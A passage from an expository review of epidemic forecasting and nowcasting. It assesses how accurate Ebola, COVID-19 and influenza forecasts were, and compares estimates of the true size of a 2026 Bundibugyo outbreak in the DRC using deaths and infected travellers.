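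The published version included chance in who infects whom, but the best version left it out. Leaving out chance usually makes forecasts overconfident, so this result is surprising. The likely explanation is that these forecasts were already too wide. At one week, their average spread was equivalent to a standard deviation of 91 cases. If they had been well calibrated and roughly normal, the average error would have been about 73 cases, but it was 42. At three weeks, it would have been about 184 cases, but it was 93.

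The forecasts were too high, as in the RAPIDD challenge. One week ahead, about 56% of the predicted probability was above the later count, and five weeks ahead, 72% was. R was again falling, from an estimated 2.9 in August to 0.3 in February.

### Other forecasts for North Kivu and Ituri

Kelly, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time predictions of the 2018–2019 Ebola virus disease outbreak*, used a Hawkes process, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of new cases at time t is

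λ(t) = μ + K Σ g(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over all earlier cases. μ is a constant background rate, K is the average number of later cases that each case triggers, and g describes how those later cases are spread over the following days. K plays the same role as R and stays constant during a forecast. The fitted g put most of the triggered cases within a week, although the serial interval of Ebola disease is about two weeks. A short-term forecast can still be accurate despite this error, because K and g together only have to reproduce the recent growth.

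The team made three forecasts of the total on 16 June 2019, which turned out to be 2,136:

- Three weeks ahead, the median was 2,206, with a 95% interval from 2,079 to 2,401.
- Six weeks ahead, it was 2,236 (1,881–2,773).
- Nine weeks ahead, it was 1,892 (1,525–2,641).

All three intervals contained the count, but this is only one outcome, and the intervals were wide. The nine-week interval was 1,116 cases wide, more than the 824 cases the outbreak added in that time. The team's next nine-week forecast, for 18 August, had a median of 2,544 (2,273–3,205). The count had already reached 2,774 by 5 August, so the median was at least 230 cases too low.

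Kelly and colleagues also give average errors per day of 4.85, 4.96 and 6.73 cases for the three horizons. Dividing the final errors by the number of days gives 3.3, 2.4 and 3.9, so the published figures must measure something else, perhaps the errors in each day's count.

In *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic*, Roosa, Tariq and colleagues (2020) fitted growth curves to the weekly cases without simulating transmission. They compared seven approaches in 29 weekly forecasts between March and September 2019. The simplest was a logistic curve. Others allowed an uneven rise and fall, a steady level after the peak, two peaks, or several overlapping waves. One approach used the logistic curve unless a more complicated curve's intervals covered the past data better.

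Across the 29 forecasts, the switching approach missed the next four weekly counts by an average of about 23 cases, and its 95% intervals contained 72% of those counts. The logistic curve missed by an average of 39 cases, and its intervals contained 25% of the counts. The switching approach did worst in April, May and early June, when weekly counts went up and down and its intervals contained only 55% of them. The curves that fitted past data best often forecast poorly. For example, when the outbreak declined in August and September, the models with overlapping waves fitted well but predicted another wave.

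Roosa and colleagues used data starting with the resurgence in February 2019, which earlier forecasts had missed, and they acknowledge that none of their own models would have predicted it. Their results therefore don't cover the moment when a forecast would have been most useful. Unlike in West Africa, the errors did not fall steadily as more data came in.

### The COVID-19 and influenza hubs

CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. It compared them with a baseline that repeated last week's number, with a range based on past weekly changes. One week ahead, 11 models had a better average weighted interval score than the baseline, and four weeks ahead 19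 did. The models' errors grew with the horizon, but the baseline's grew faster.

Over all horizons, the hub's combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline. A few teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead. The two that did so for every state had errors about three to four times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Most of the increase came from predicting too few deaths, because the models gave too little probability to another wave.

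Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million of them, made between July 2020 and December 2021 for the country, states and counties. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' counts even one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, as the Omicron variant spread, the count was outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

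The European hub collected forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found that the combined forecast of cases lost most of its advantage over the baseline at longer horizons, with its typical error rising from 62% of the baseline's one week ahead to 90% four weeks ahead. For deaths, it rose only from 69% to 76%.

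CDC runs a similar project, FluSight, for influenza. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored FluSight's combined forecast of weekly hospital admissions over three winters, from 2022–23 to 2024–25. At the state level, the combined forecast's error was between 60% and 75% of the baseline's. In November 2026, FluSight combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026).

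The next table puts these records together. An arrow leads from the shortest horizon to the longest, and "combined" means the hub's combined forecast.

| Record | Models or teams | Horizons | Baseline | Error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly Ebola cases, Western Area (Funk and colleagues) | 1 | 1–3 weeks | Autoregression | 42 → 93 cases; baseline 43 → 73 | Not given; p-value 0.26 → 0.03 |
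| Total Ebola cases, DRC (Kelly and colleagues) | 1 | 3–9 weeks | None | 70 → 244 cases | One forecast per horizon, all inside |
| Weekly Ebola cases, DRC (Roosa and colleagues) | 7 | 1–4 weeks | Logistic curve | 23 cases over all four weeks; baseline 39 | 72% over all four weeks; baseline 25% |
| Weekly COVID-19 deaths, US (Cramer and colleagues) | 28 | 1–4 weeks | Last week's count | Best model's WIS 25 → 40; baseline 36 → 70 | Combined: 90% over all horizons |
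| Weekly COVID-19 cases, US (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*) | 26 | 1–4 weeks | Last week's count | Larger at four weeks than at one; 15 of 22 teams no better than baseline in the states | As low as 23% for one team; worse at four weeks than at one |
| Weekly COVID-19 cases, Europe (Sherratt and colleagues) | 23 | 1–4 weeks | Last week's count | Combined: 0.62 → 0.90 of baseline | Combined: about 95% → clearly lower |
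| Weekly COVID-19 deaths, Europe (Sherratt and colleagues) | 20 | 1–4 weeks | Last week's count | Combined: 0.69 → 0.76 of baseline | Combined: about 95% throughout |
| Weekly influenza admissions, US states (Frutos and colleagues) | 26–30 | Current week to 3 weeks ahead | Last week's count | Combined: 0.60–0.75 of baseline, by season | Combined: 81–92%, by season |

The COVID-19 teams and the teams behind FluSight's combined forecast submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known. This makes the hub records more reliable than most tests on past data, in which a modeller can adjust a method until it works. The errors in different rows aren't comparable, because the baselines differ and some outbreaks were much easier to predict than others.

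### Why combined forecasts do well

When several teams forecast the same number, some are too high and others too low, and an average cancels part of these errors. Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

When the correlation between teams' errors (ρ) is 0.5, combining two forecasts reduces the typical error by 13%, four by 21% and ten by 26%. The reduction can't exceed 29% however many teams are combined, because the errors they share don't cancel.

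The European data follow this pattern. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) recombined the hub's forecasts for five countries into groups of every possible size. Most of the improvement came as groups grew from two to four models. With few exceptions, groups of four or more beat the baseline.

Hubs usually combine forecasts with a median, because one extreme forecast can badly distort a mean. If five teams predict 40, 45, 50, 55 and 500 cases, the mean is 138 and the median is 50. Hubs take the median separately at each percentile of the forecast, which also limits the effect of extreme forecasts on the intervals. In Sherratt and colleagues' comparison, a plain mean of the one-week forecasts of deaths had 1.81 times the baseline's error, while the median had 0.61 times.

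Giving more weight to teams that have recently done well has had mixed results. In each FluSight season, at least one weighted version beat the plain median, by 3% to 20% for the national forecasts. But the best version was different each season, so nobody could have known beforehand which to use. In 2022–23, the weighted means had two to four times the plain median's error. Becker and colleagues also tried keeping only the three, five, eight or ten models that had done best in the previous four weeks. This gave no consistent advantage, and for deaths it often made the forecast worse. Mixing different types of model didn't clearly help either.

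A combined forecast is rarely the best one for any particular week. Among the US forecasts of deaths, it ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time. Its overall error was 61% of the baseline's, and one team's model came very close at 63%. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers ten weeks in late 2020, when the combined forecasts had good coverage but did not clearly beat the best single models.

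### Turning points

Teams tend to make the same mistake when an epidemic changes direction, so combining their forecasts helps least then. Suppose weekly cases have risen by 50% a week to 225, and then start to fall by 20% a week. A forecast that continues the rise gives 338 cases for the next week and 1,139 for the fourth, but the actual counts are 180 and 92. The baseline's forecast of 225 is much closer both times. A model that follows trends well can therefore be less accurate than the baseline around a peak, even if it is more accurate in most other weeks.

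Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained the later count less than 80% of the time. For US cases, teams were most likely to confidently predict a rise for weeks when the epidemic was peaking. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes a quieter period in early 2021, when control measures hardly changed. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but the rebound that the Alpha variant caused in March was still hard to predict.

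This hasn't changed much since. CDC warned in November 2026 that the combined influenza forecast may not reliably predict rapid changes. CDC reported in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) that accuracy had again declined during rapid changes that season.

Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring forecasts only at turning points would be misleading. A model that predicted a dramatic change every week would score well on the few occasions when one came, and its many false alarms would not count against it.

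### Why cases are harder to forecast than deaths

People who die of COVID-19 have usually been ill for some time, so many of those who will die next month have already caught the virus. Nearly all the models in the US record of death forecasts used reported cases as an input. Case forecasters have no equally good early signal. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts only slightly, and results with wastewater have been mixed.

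The time from infection to death also varies a lot between patients, so deaths rise gradually after a sudden jump in infections, while cases rise more sharply. Because the typical serial interval of COVID-19 is less than a week, a four-week forecast of cases has to cover more than four rounds of infection, most of them among people who aren't yet infected when the forecast is made.

Reporting adds to the difficulty of forecasting cases. The number of reported cases depends on who gets tested, which can change quickly, while authorities record deaths more consistently and correct the counts less often. In Europe, vaccination also made trends in deaths change more slowly during the period that Sherratt and colleagues studied.

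Hospital admissions share some of these advantages. Patients reach hospital some days after infection, and counts of severely ill people depend less on testing habits than counts of mild cases do. But the hub records don't show how large the benefit is, because FluSight's admissions and the COVID-19 cases come from different diseases and years.

For Ebola, deaths may provide less of an advantage. Some patients first come to the authorities' attention when they die, so a death and a case can enter the records on the same day.

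### Machine-learning forecasters

Few tests compare machine learning with transmission models directly. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods, from a simple baseline to large pretrained forecasting models, on 40 sets of past data. None of the 15 is a transmission model, so the benchmark can't show whether machine learning works better than simulating an epidemic.

Live results are more informative. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, which treats an influenza season somewhat like a picture with a missing part and fills in the future weeks. In its first FluSight season, 2022–23, it ranked ninth of 17 by average error, and its 50% intervals contained only 36% of the counts. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that an improved version was among the top models in 2024–25,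 when 38 models had enough forecasts for CDC to evaluate. Machine learning can therefore compete in live forecasting of a familiar disease. It hasn't replaced other methods, and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists a team with a branching-process model among its contributors. In earlier US forecasting of COVID-19 deaths, the leading models included both transmission models and mainly statistical ones.

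Some modellers combine a language model with a transmission model. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives people's pre-pandemic contact diaries, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and estimates which contacts each person would keep. The transmission model uses these contacts to simulate the next week, and the result goes back to the language model for the week after.

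Mao and colleagues tested this on French hospital admissions, with forecasts from 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020. The approach had an average WIS of 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same transmission model with contacts based on mobility data, and 3,047 for the best of three statistical methods. One week ahead, it was no better than the best statistical method (782 against 781), so the gain came at longer horizons. Forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before the second lockdown, had the largest errors.

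The test was retrospective, and the language models' training data included text written after 2020, which may have described how the wave developed. This information doesn't seem to have helped the forecasts much, since they overestimated contacts by about 50% four weeks ahead when restrictions tightened. A live test on a new epidemic would settle whether it helped.

### A new outbreak with a few weeks of data

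Most of these results come from diseases with months or years of data from many places. The shortest series in *EpiCastBench* has 60 observations, and the methods tested on it use 24 observations to predict the next 12, so a single training example spans 36 weeks of weekly reports. FluSight's weighted forecasts also need several weeks of past scores, and a small Ebola outbreak may be over by then.

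The forecasts for Western Area come closest to forecasting a new outbreak, since they begin in the third week of the outbreak there, although the scores don't show how good the first few were. A two-week horizon is about one serial interval for Ebola and more than two for COVID-19, so Ebola should be easier to predict at the same horizon. But Ebola counts are often small, which gives chance a larger effect.

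Combining forecasts is the easiest part to apply elsewhere. A plain median requires no past scores, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that combining about four teams' forecasts gives most of the benefit. Those teams would still share any mistake that comes from the data, such as reading a backlog of tests as a rise in cases.

Forecasters can also start scoring their own work in the first weeks. Funk and colleagues found that the ranking of their 16 versions hardly changed after the early part of the epidemic. If they had checked at the time, they could have replaced the poorly calibrated version they were publishing. To save storage space, they also kept the full forecasts only for Western Area, so nobody can find out how well the forecasts for other areas did.

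## Estimating the cases that reports miss

Teams that forecast the same outbreak usually start from the same reported count, so they share its errors. Some cases are missing from the count because their reports are late, and others because nobody will ever report them. Forecasters can estimate the late cases from past reporting delays, but they need evidence other than case reports, such as deaths or infected travellers, to estimate the rest.

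### Correcting for late reports

The usual tool for a nowcast is a reporting triangle, a table that sorts cases by when the patients fell ill and how long their reports took to arrive. Here is one at the end of week 4, in an outbreak where every report arrives within two weeks:

| Week of onset | Reported the same week | Reported one week later | Reported two weeks later | Reported so far | Estimated total |
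|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | – | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 12 | – | – | 12 | 30 |

All cases from weeks 1 and 2 have now been reported. Of those 35 cases, 14 (40%) were reported in the same week and 28 (80%) by the end of the next week. Week 4 has 12 reported cases so far. If those are 40% of its total, the estimate for that week is 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30. Week 3 has had one more week of reporting and has 20 cases so far, so its estimate is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25. By these estimates the outbreak has grown every week, although fewer cases have been reported so far for week 4 than for week 3.

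The estimate for the latest week is also the least certain. Even if the 40% is exactly right, the estimate of 30 has a standard error of about seven cases, compared with 2.5 for week 3, because chance affects how many reports arrive early. The 40% may itself be wrong. If only 30% of the cases are in, the true number is 40, and if half are in, it is 24.

This error grows in a forecast, because the latest week affects both the starting level and the growth rate. A rise from 25 to 30 cases is 20% growth a week, which gives a forecast of 43 new cases two weeks later. With 40 cases in week 4, the growth is 60% a week and the forecast is 102. The nowcast differs by a factor of 1.33 and the forecast by 1.33³, or 2.4. Estimating growth over more weeks reduces the problem, but the forecaster then takes longer to notice a real change.

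In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, cases are reported an average of about five days after onset, according to Imperial College London's *How We Track an Epidemic in Real Time* (2026), and laboratory confirmation often comes later. The college's modellers and their Congolese partners estimate the delays separately for different areas and types of case, because a single average would make an outbreak in a remote area with slow reporting appear to be fading.

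A simple average of the delays among recently reported patients is too short. A patient who fell ill a week ago and is already on the list can't have waited more than a week, and patients with longer waits aren't on the list yet. Using this average makes the nowcast too low. Software such as epiforecasts' *EpiNow2* corrects for the missing longer delays, but it can't predict sudden changes in reporting. When a laboratory clears a backlog, many old cases arrive at once, and past delays are a poor guide to how many are still to come.

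### Cases that never enter the count

A reporting triangle accounts for only the cases that somebody eventually reports. If surveillance teams find half of all patients, the nowcast of 30 in the example means 60 people fell ill, and the other 30 will never appear in the triangle.

If teams always find the same share of cases, reports grow at the same rate as the epidemic. When that share is 30%, a forecast of future reports can be accurate even though the estimated size of the outbreak is too small by a factor of more than three. The missed cases still matter for decisions about vaccine doses and contact tracing, and for judging whether the outbreak might die out by chance, which is much less likely with 60 active cases than with the 18 reported.

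When the share changes, it distorts the growth as well:

growth factor of reports = growth factor of cases × change in the share reported

In the reports alone, a rise from 30% to 60% in the share of cases reported looks the same as a doubling of the epidemic. Sometimes the apparent growth is too fast to be believed. The DRC's confirmed count went from 125 on 27 May 2026 to 381 a week later. With a serial interval of 15 days, that growth would require an R of about 11, far above any plausible value for Ebola disease, so most of the rise must have come from increased testing. A smaller increase in testing is more likely to mislead a forecaster, because the apparent growth is plausible.

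### The outbreak declared in May 2026

WHO received reports on 5 May 2026 of a cluster of severe illness and deaths, including deaths among health workers, in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province. Nine days later, the national laboratory tested 13 blood samples from another part of the province and found Bundibugyo virus in eight. The DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks on 15 May, and WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, as *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* recounts. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks before, in 2007 and 2012, and had no licensed vaccine or treatment.

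Almost all the cases in the first counts were suspected, with 336 suspected and eight confirmed in the DRC by 16 May. When the authorities reclassified suspected cases by test result in the last days of May, the suspected count fell by 790 and the confirmed count rose by 196. If few new suspected cases came in during those days, about a quarter of the people who left the suspected list had the virus. The true share could differ, since the published totals don't show how many people joined the list.

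The authorities then stopped publishing full suspected counts. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a report from a group that compiles case records, still includes the 906 suspected cases of 27 May, because public sources don't show which of them tested negative. Adding these to the later confirmed cases would count some patients twice and include many people who never had Ebola.

Confirmed counts needed corrections too. In one July report, the total for Ituri was 1,772, but the figures for its health zones added up to 1,706. Another report that month contained a large jump, mainly because the authorities had merged provincial databases. The reports for 28 and 29 July never came out. A forecaster who treated each day's increase as that day's new cases would have wrongly inferred two days without cases and several surges.

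### Working back from deaths

McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) made one of the first estimates of the outbreak's true size in *Estimation of the size of the outbreak of Ebola disease*. The team, from Imperial College London, WHO and health institutions in both countries, assumed that the authorities were recording deaths more completely than cases. There had been 88 suspected deaths by 16 May. If the case fatality ratio (CFR), the share of patients who die, is 30%, then 88 deaths correspond to 293 patients who have either died or recovered.

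Many other patients had fallen ill too recently to have died. In the 2012 outbreak, deaths came 11.37 days after onset on average. If every death came exactly that long after onset and cases doubled every 14 days, the number of cases would have grown by a factor of 2^(11.37/14), or 1.76, since the people now dead fell ill. Real delays vary, and McCabe and colleagues allowed for this with a gamma distribution:

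cases = deaths × (1 + r/β)^α / CFR

Here r is the growth rate, 0.050 per day for a doubling time of 14 days. The shape α is 4.42 and the rate β is 0.388 per day. The factor for growth is 1.71, and the estimate is 501 cases.

The 95% interval around that estimate is 402 to 612 cases, but it accounts only for random variation in the number of deaths. The assumptions matter more, since doubling times from 7 to 21 days and CFRs from 24% to 40% give estimates from 319 to 1,008 cases.

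The model also implies a start date for the outbreak, which can be compared with the records. An outbreak that started with one case and doubled every 14 days would take 124 days to reach 501 cases, so it would have begun in mid-January. With a doubling time of seven days, it would have begun around 10 March. The earliest onset that Akem and Oben found in public documents was on 24 April. Unless the virus passed from animals to people several times, or spread unusually fast at first, it must have circulated unnoticed for weeks or months. In Scientific American's *Just how big is the new Ebola outbreak?*, McCabe said that the outbreak's size when it was detected had raised the alarm.

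On 20 May, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and Okware (2026) updated the estimate in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, replacing the 88 deaths with 131 and correcting the three CFRs to 26%, 33% and 40%. With a doubling time of 14 days and the middle CFR, the formula gives about 680 cases instead of 501. Two days later, the count of suspected deaths was down to 119, so death counts were subject to revision just as case counts were.

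The version of *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* published in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in June (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) started from 240 suspected and confirmed deaths up to 27 May and assumed that between 30% and 100% of them were due to Ebola. With a CFR of 33% and a doubling time of ten days, the estimate is 451 cases if 30% of the deaths were due to Ebola and about 1,500 if all of them were. This assumption changes the result more than any other in the calculation. The full range of estimates based on deaths was 306 to 2,521 cases.

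The bottom of that range is probably too low. By 3 June, 381 people had tested positive. Because testing and reporting take time, most of them must have fallen ill by 27 May or very soon after.

### Working back from infected travellers

The Imperial team's other method used cases detected in Uganda. Border posts recorded an average of 1,871 people a day entering Uganda from Ituri, which has about 4.4 million inhabitants. A given resident therefore has about a 0.043% chance of crossing on a given day. If ten days pass between infection and detection, the chance that an infected person is in Uganda when detected is ten times that, or 0.43%. Uganda had detected two such people by 17 May, which gives an estimate of about 470 cases (2 ÷ 0.0043).

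The estimate is based on only two travellers, so chance alone gives it a 95% interval of 58 to 1,306. Assuming a detection window of 20 days instead of 10 halves the estimate to 235. The border data covered only four separate weeks, with some posts missing in some weeks, and left out people who crossed informally. If more people crossed than the posts recorded, the estimate is too high.

Kim, Mills and Donnelly (2026), in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*, identified two larger problems. One is that the method comes from studies of air travel, where passengers usually stay abroad long enough for an infection to show. A March 2020 survey on this border found that about 65% of trips lasted less than a day, 26% lasted between a day and a week, and only 9% were longer. An infected trader who goes home in the evening will almost certainly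 be detected in the DRC.

Kim and colleagues counted such trips as half a day and the middle group as four days. With a ten-day window, the average time in which a trip could lead to detection in Uganda is then

0.647 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 4 + 0.094 × 10 = 2.3 days

instead of ten. The same number of detected travellers therefore implies an outbreak more than four times as large. In the full calculation, which lets the time to detection vary, three detected travellers from Ituri gave 3,024 cases (752 to 7,841) instead of 683.

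The second problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The method assumes that infected people are no more likely to travel than anyone else, but all 15 infected travellers confirmed in Uganda up to 21 June had gone there for medical care. Excluding them leaves no detected travellers, so the central estimate falls to zero and the method gives only an upper limit, which is 1,936 cases for Ituri with a ten-day window. If the outbreak had been larger, an infected person travelling for some other reason would probably have been detected.

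In their June version, McCabe and colleagues warned that at least two of their three travellers had gone to seek care. This method gave them a range of 282 to 1,345 cases, and the low end corresponds to counting only one traveller.

The Epistorm group also estimated the outbreak's size from cases detected in travellers. It simulated outbreaks of many sizes, with infected people travelling according to flight and commuting data, and kept the simulations that exported as many cases as had been observed. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #1* (2026) gives a median of 773 infections on 18 May (90% interval 237 to 1,811) if other places detected every infected traveller, and 1,350 if they detected half. Four days later, *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #2* (2026), based on four infected travellers, raised the full-detection median to 1,047 (443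 to 2,043). These travellers also included people seeking care, so both estimates have the problem that Kim and colleagues describe.

### Combining several kinds of data

A model can use all these sources at once. *BVDOutbreakSize* (epiforecasts, 2026) simulates daily infections, where each day's number depends on R and on recent infections. From these it calculates the expected numbers of suspected cases, suspected deaths, confirmed cases and confirmed deaths in the DRC, and of cases and deaths among travellers to Uganda. Each series has its own delays and proportion reported. The fitting gives more weight to simulated epidemics that match all the series together. A language model drafted the code and analysis, and the researchers, some of them from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reviewed and revised them.

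Combining sources helps because their weaknesses differ. A sudden increase in testing, for example, raises the number of confirmed cases but not the number of patients who travel to Uganda. The estimate still depends on what the modellers assume about each source. They took some of their starting assumptions from the Imperial report, so agreement between their estimate and Imperial's would not be fully independent confirmation. Most of the information came from suspected cases and deaths, and by June the authorities had stopped publishing the figures the model relied on.

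For 13 June, the group estimated between 2,321 and 8,011 infections (a 90% interval). ECDC compared this with the 782 confirmed cases for that date and got 3.0 to 10.2 infections per confirmed case. The data left the case fatality ratio (CFR) uncertain, with an interval of 28% to 61%. A given number of deaths implies more than twice as many infections at a CFR of 28% as at 61%.

Delay accounts for part of that ratio. If it takes two weeks to confirm an infection and infections double every two weeks, there will always be twice as many infections as confirmed cases, even if the authorities eventually find every infection. On these assumptions, only the remaining factor of 1.5 to 5.1 would be due to infections that are never reported.

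epiforecasts also publishes forecasts of each series for the coming week and keeps the data and results of every release, so anyone can score the forecasts against later reports. Good scores would be useful to hospitals but would say little about the size estimate. If the reported share is constant and reports double in a month, the confirmed count goes from 782 to 1,564 whether the true number started at 2,321 or at 8,011.

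### Why the estimates differ

The company BlueDot also made an estimate from travellers. BlueDot's *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) used 14 cases exported to Uganda. The following table compares it with the others:

| Estimate | Date | Evidence | Estimated number | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues | 16–17 May | Deaths; 2 travellers | 400–800 cases | 336 suspected | 1.2–2.4 |
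| Epistorm | 18 May | 2 travellers | 773 infections (237–1,811) | 516 suspected | 1.5 (0.5–3.5) |
| Epistorm | 22 May | 4 travellers | 1,047 infections (443–2,043) | 904 suspected | 1.2 (0.5–2.3) |
| McCabe and colleagues | 27 May | Deaths; 3 travellers | 280–2,520 cases | 1,031 suspected or confirmed | 0.3–2.4 |
| BlueDot | 9 June | 14 travellers | 1,345 cases (735–2,255) | Confirmed | About 2 |
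| epiforecasts | 13 June | Cases, deaths and travellers | 2,321–8,011 infections | 782 confirmed | 3.0–10.2 |

ECDC gives the ratio for Epistorm's first estimate as 1.16 (0.4 to 2.7), but it should be 1.5. All three of ECDC's numbers match a division by 668, the number of patients' contacts in Epistorm's report, instead of 516, the number of suspected cases. By coincidence, 1.16 is the correct median for 22 May, but the range for that date is narrower.

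The ratios for May and June aren't comparable, so they don't show that surveillance got much worse. The first four rows compare an estimate with counts that consist mostly of suspected cases, many of whom had something else, while the last two use confirmed cases only. The Imperial team's estimate of 400 to 800 would be 50 to 100 times the eight confirmed cases of 16 May, and its range for 27 May would be 2 to 20 times the 125 confirmed cases of that day. Measured against confirmed cases, the authorities were finding a larger share of cases in June than in mid-May, as one would expect when testing expands.

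The estimates also count different things. Epistorm and epiforecasts count infections, including people who have no symptoms yet, while the Imperial team's method based on deaths counts people who have fallen ill. In a growing outbreak, the number of infections can be much larger. The first and last rows are also four weeks apart, and an outbreak that doubles every two weeks would quadruple in that time.

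Even after allowing for all this, the estimates disagree. The top of BlueDot's range is just below the bottom of epiforecasts' range four days later. The short trips that Kim and colleagues describe could explain a gap in this direction, since they make estimates from travellers too low. But care-seeking would make those estimates too high, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

McCabe and colleagues took the rough agreement between their two methods as support for the conclusion that many cases were going undetected. The conclusion was probably right, but the agreement is weak evidence for it. Both ranges for 27 May include totals well below the 1,031 suspected and confirmed cases, and the estimate from travellers could have been several times higher or lower with different assumptions about who crosses the border and why. The rapid rise in positive tests over the following weeks is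 better evidence that cases were being missed.

### The claim of an outbreak three times as large

In August, news spread that the outbreak might be three times its official size. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) attributes this to Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), who said that "only 30-40% of cases" were being detected. At those rates, the true total would be 2.5 to 3.3 times the reported number. The European infectious disease society ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) gives 5,514 confirmed cases by 22 August, so Boum's figures imply a true total of roughly 14,000 to 18,000.

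Boum credited the estimate to various experts and academics, and the article names no study, method or date, so it can't count as a separate estimate alongside those in the table. Boum gave reasons to expect many missed cases. The illness is milder than the disease caused by the Zaire species of Ebola virus and lacks the typical bleeding, and teams were tracing only about 16% of patients' contacts. These facts make under-reporting likely, but they aren't enough to determine whether the factor is two, three or five.

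The number of deaths can be used for a rough estimate of missed cases. By 14 November, the DRC had 11,376 confirmed cases, of whom 5,568 had died, according to Global.health. That is a case fatality ratio (CFR) of 49%, well above the 33% of the two earlier outbreaks. If the true CFR is 33% and every death was recorded, there were about 17,000 cases, or 1.5 times the count. With a CFR of 26% the ratio is 1.9, and with 40% it is 1.2. New cases were adding only about 4% a week to the total by then, so the correction for recent patients who may still die is small. For the true number of cases to be three times the count, the authorities would have to be missing about half of all deaths at a CFR of 33%, or the CFR would have to be about 16%.

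Half of the deaths could have gone unreported. Boum said that 97% of deaths in one August week had occurred outside Ebola treatment centres, where some could easily go untested. But the high share of deaths among reported cases may also mean that this outbreak is deadlier than earlier ones, perhaps because patients get care late. If so, fewer cases are missing. Testing a random sample of households for antibodies could help settle the question, as the antibody study in Singapore did for the 2009 influenza forecasts.

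## Projections under assumed control measures, checked against later counts

CDC published scenario projections early in two large Ebola outbreaks, in 2014 and 2026, and later counts are now available for both.

### The 2014 projection of 1.4 million cases

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, September 2014) projected the West African epidemic for Liberia and Sierra Leone. It used a spreadsheet model that moved people daily between four states: susceptible, incubating, infectious and recovered. In the model, patients were infectious for six days. Those in a treatment unit, or at home with precautions and a safe burial if they died, infected fewer than one other person on average. Patients at home without effective isolation infected more.

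The team adjusted the share of patients in each setting, the risk of transmission there and the number of cases arriving from outside until they judged by eye that the model's curve matched the reported cases.

To correct for missed cases, the modelers compared the number of hospital beds that the model predicted would be in use on 28 August with the number that experts believed were in use. The experts' number was about 2.5 times the model's, so the modelers multiplied reported cases by 2.5. This correction depends on the model's assumptions about hospital care. If twice as many patients were going to hospital as the model assumed, twice as many beds would be full even if no cases had been missed.

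The model projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, and 550,000 by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. With the correction, the January figure was 1.4 million, or more than one in eight inhabitants.

A rise from 8,000 to 550,000 cases in 112 days means cases double about every 18 days. With a doubling time of 15 days, the same 8,000 cases would become 1.4 million even without the correction, and with 25 days, about 180,000. The team gave doubling times of 15 to 20 days for Liberia and 30 to 40 for Sierra Leone, so the data were consistent with very different totals for January.

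Eleven days after the last data, the model's total for Liberia was 9% too high, and after 16 days its total for Sierra Leone was 7% too low. These small errors are weak support for a projection over almost five months, because the check covered only about two weeks and most of the cases in the totals had already occurred when the team fitted the model. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be better.

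Akst reports in *Study* that Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea together had 25,178 reported cases by 1 April 2015. The uncorrected projection for January was more than 20 times as high, although it excluded Guinea.

### The defence that it described inaction

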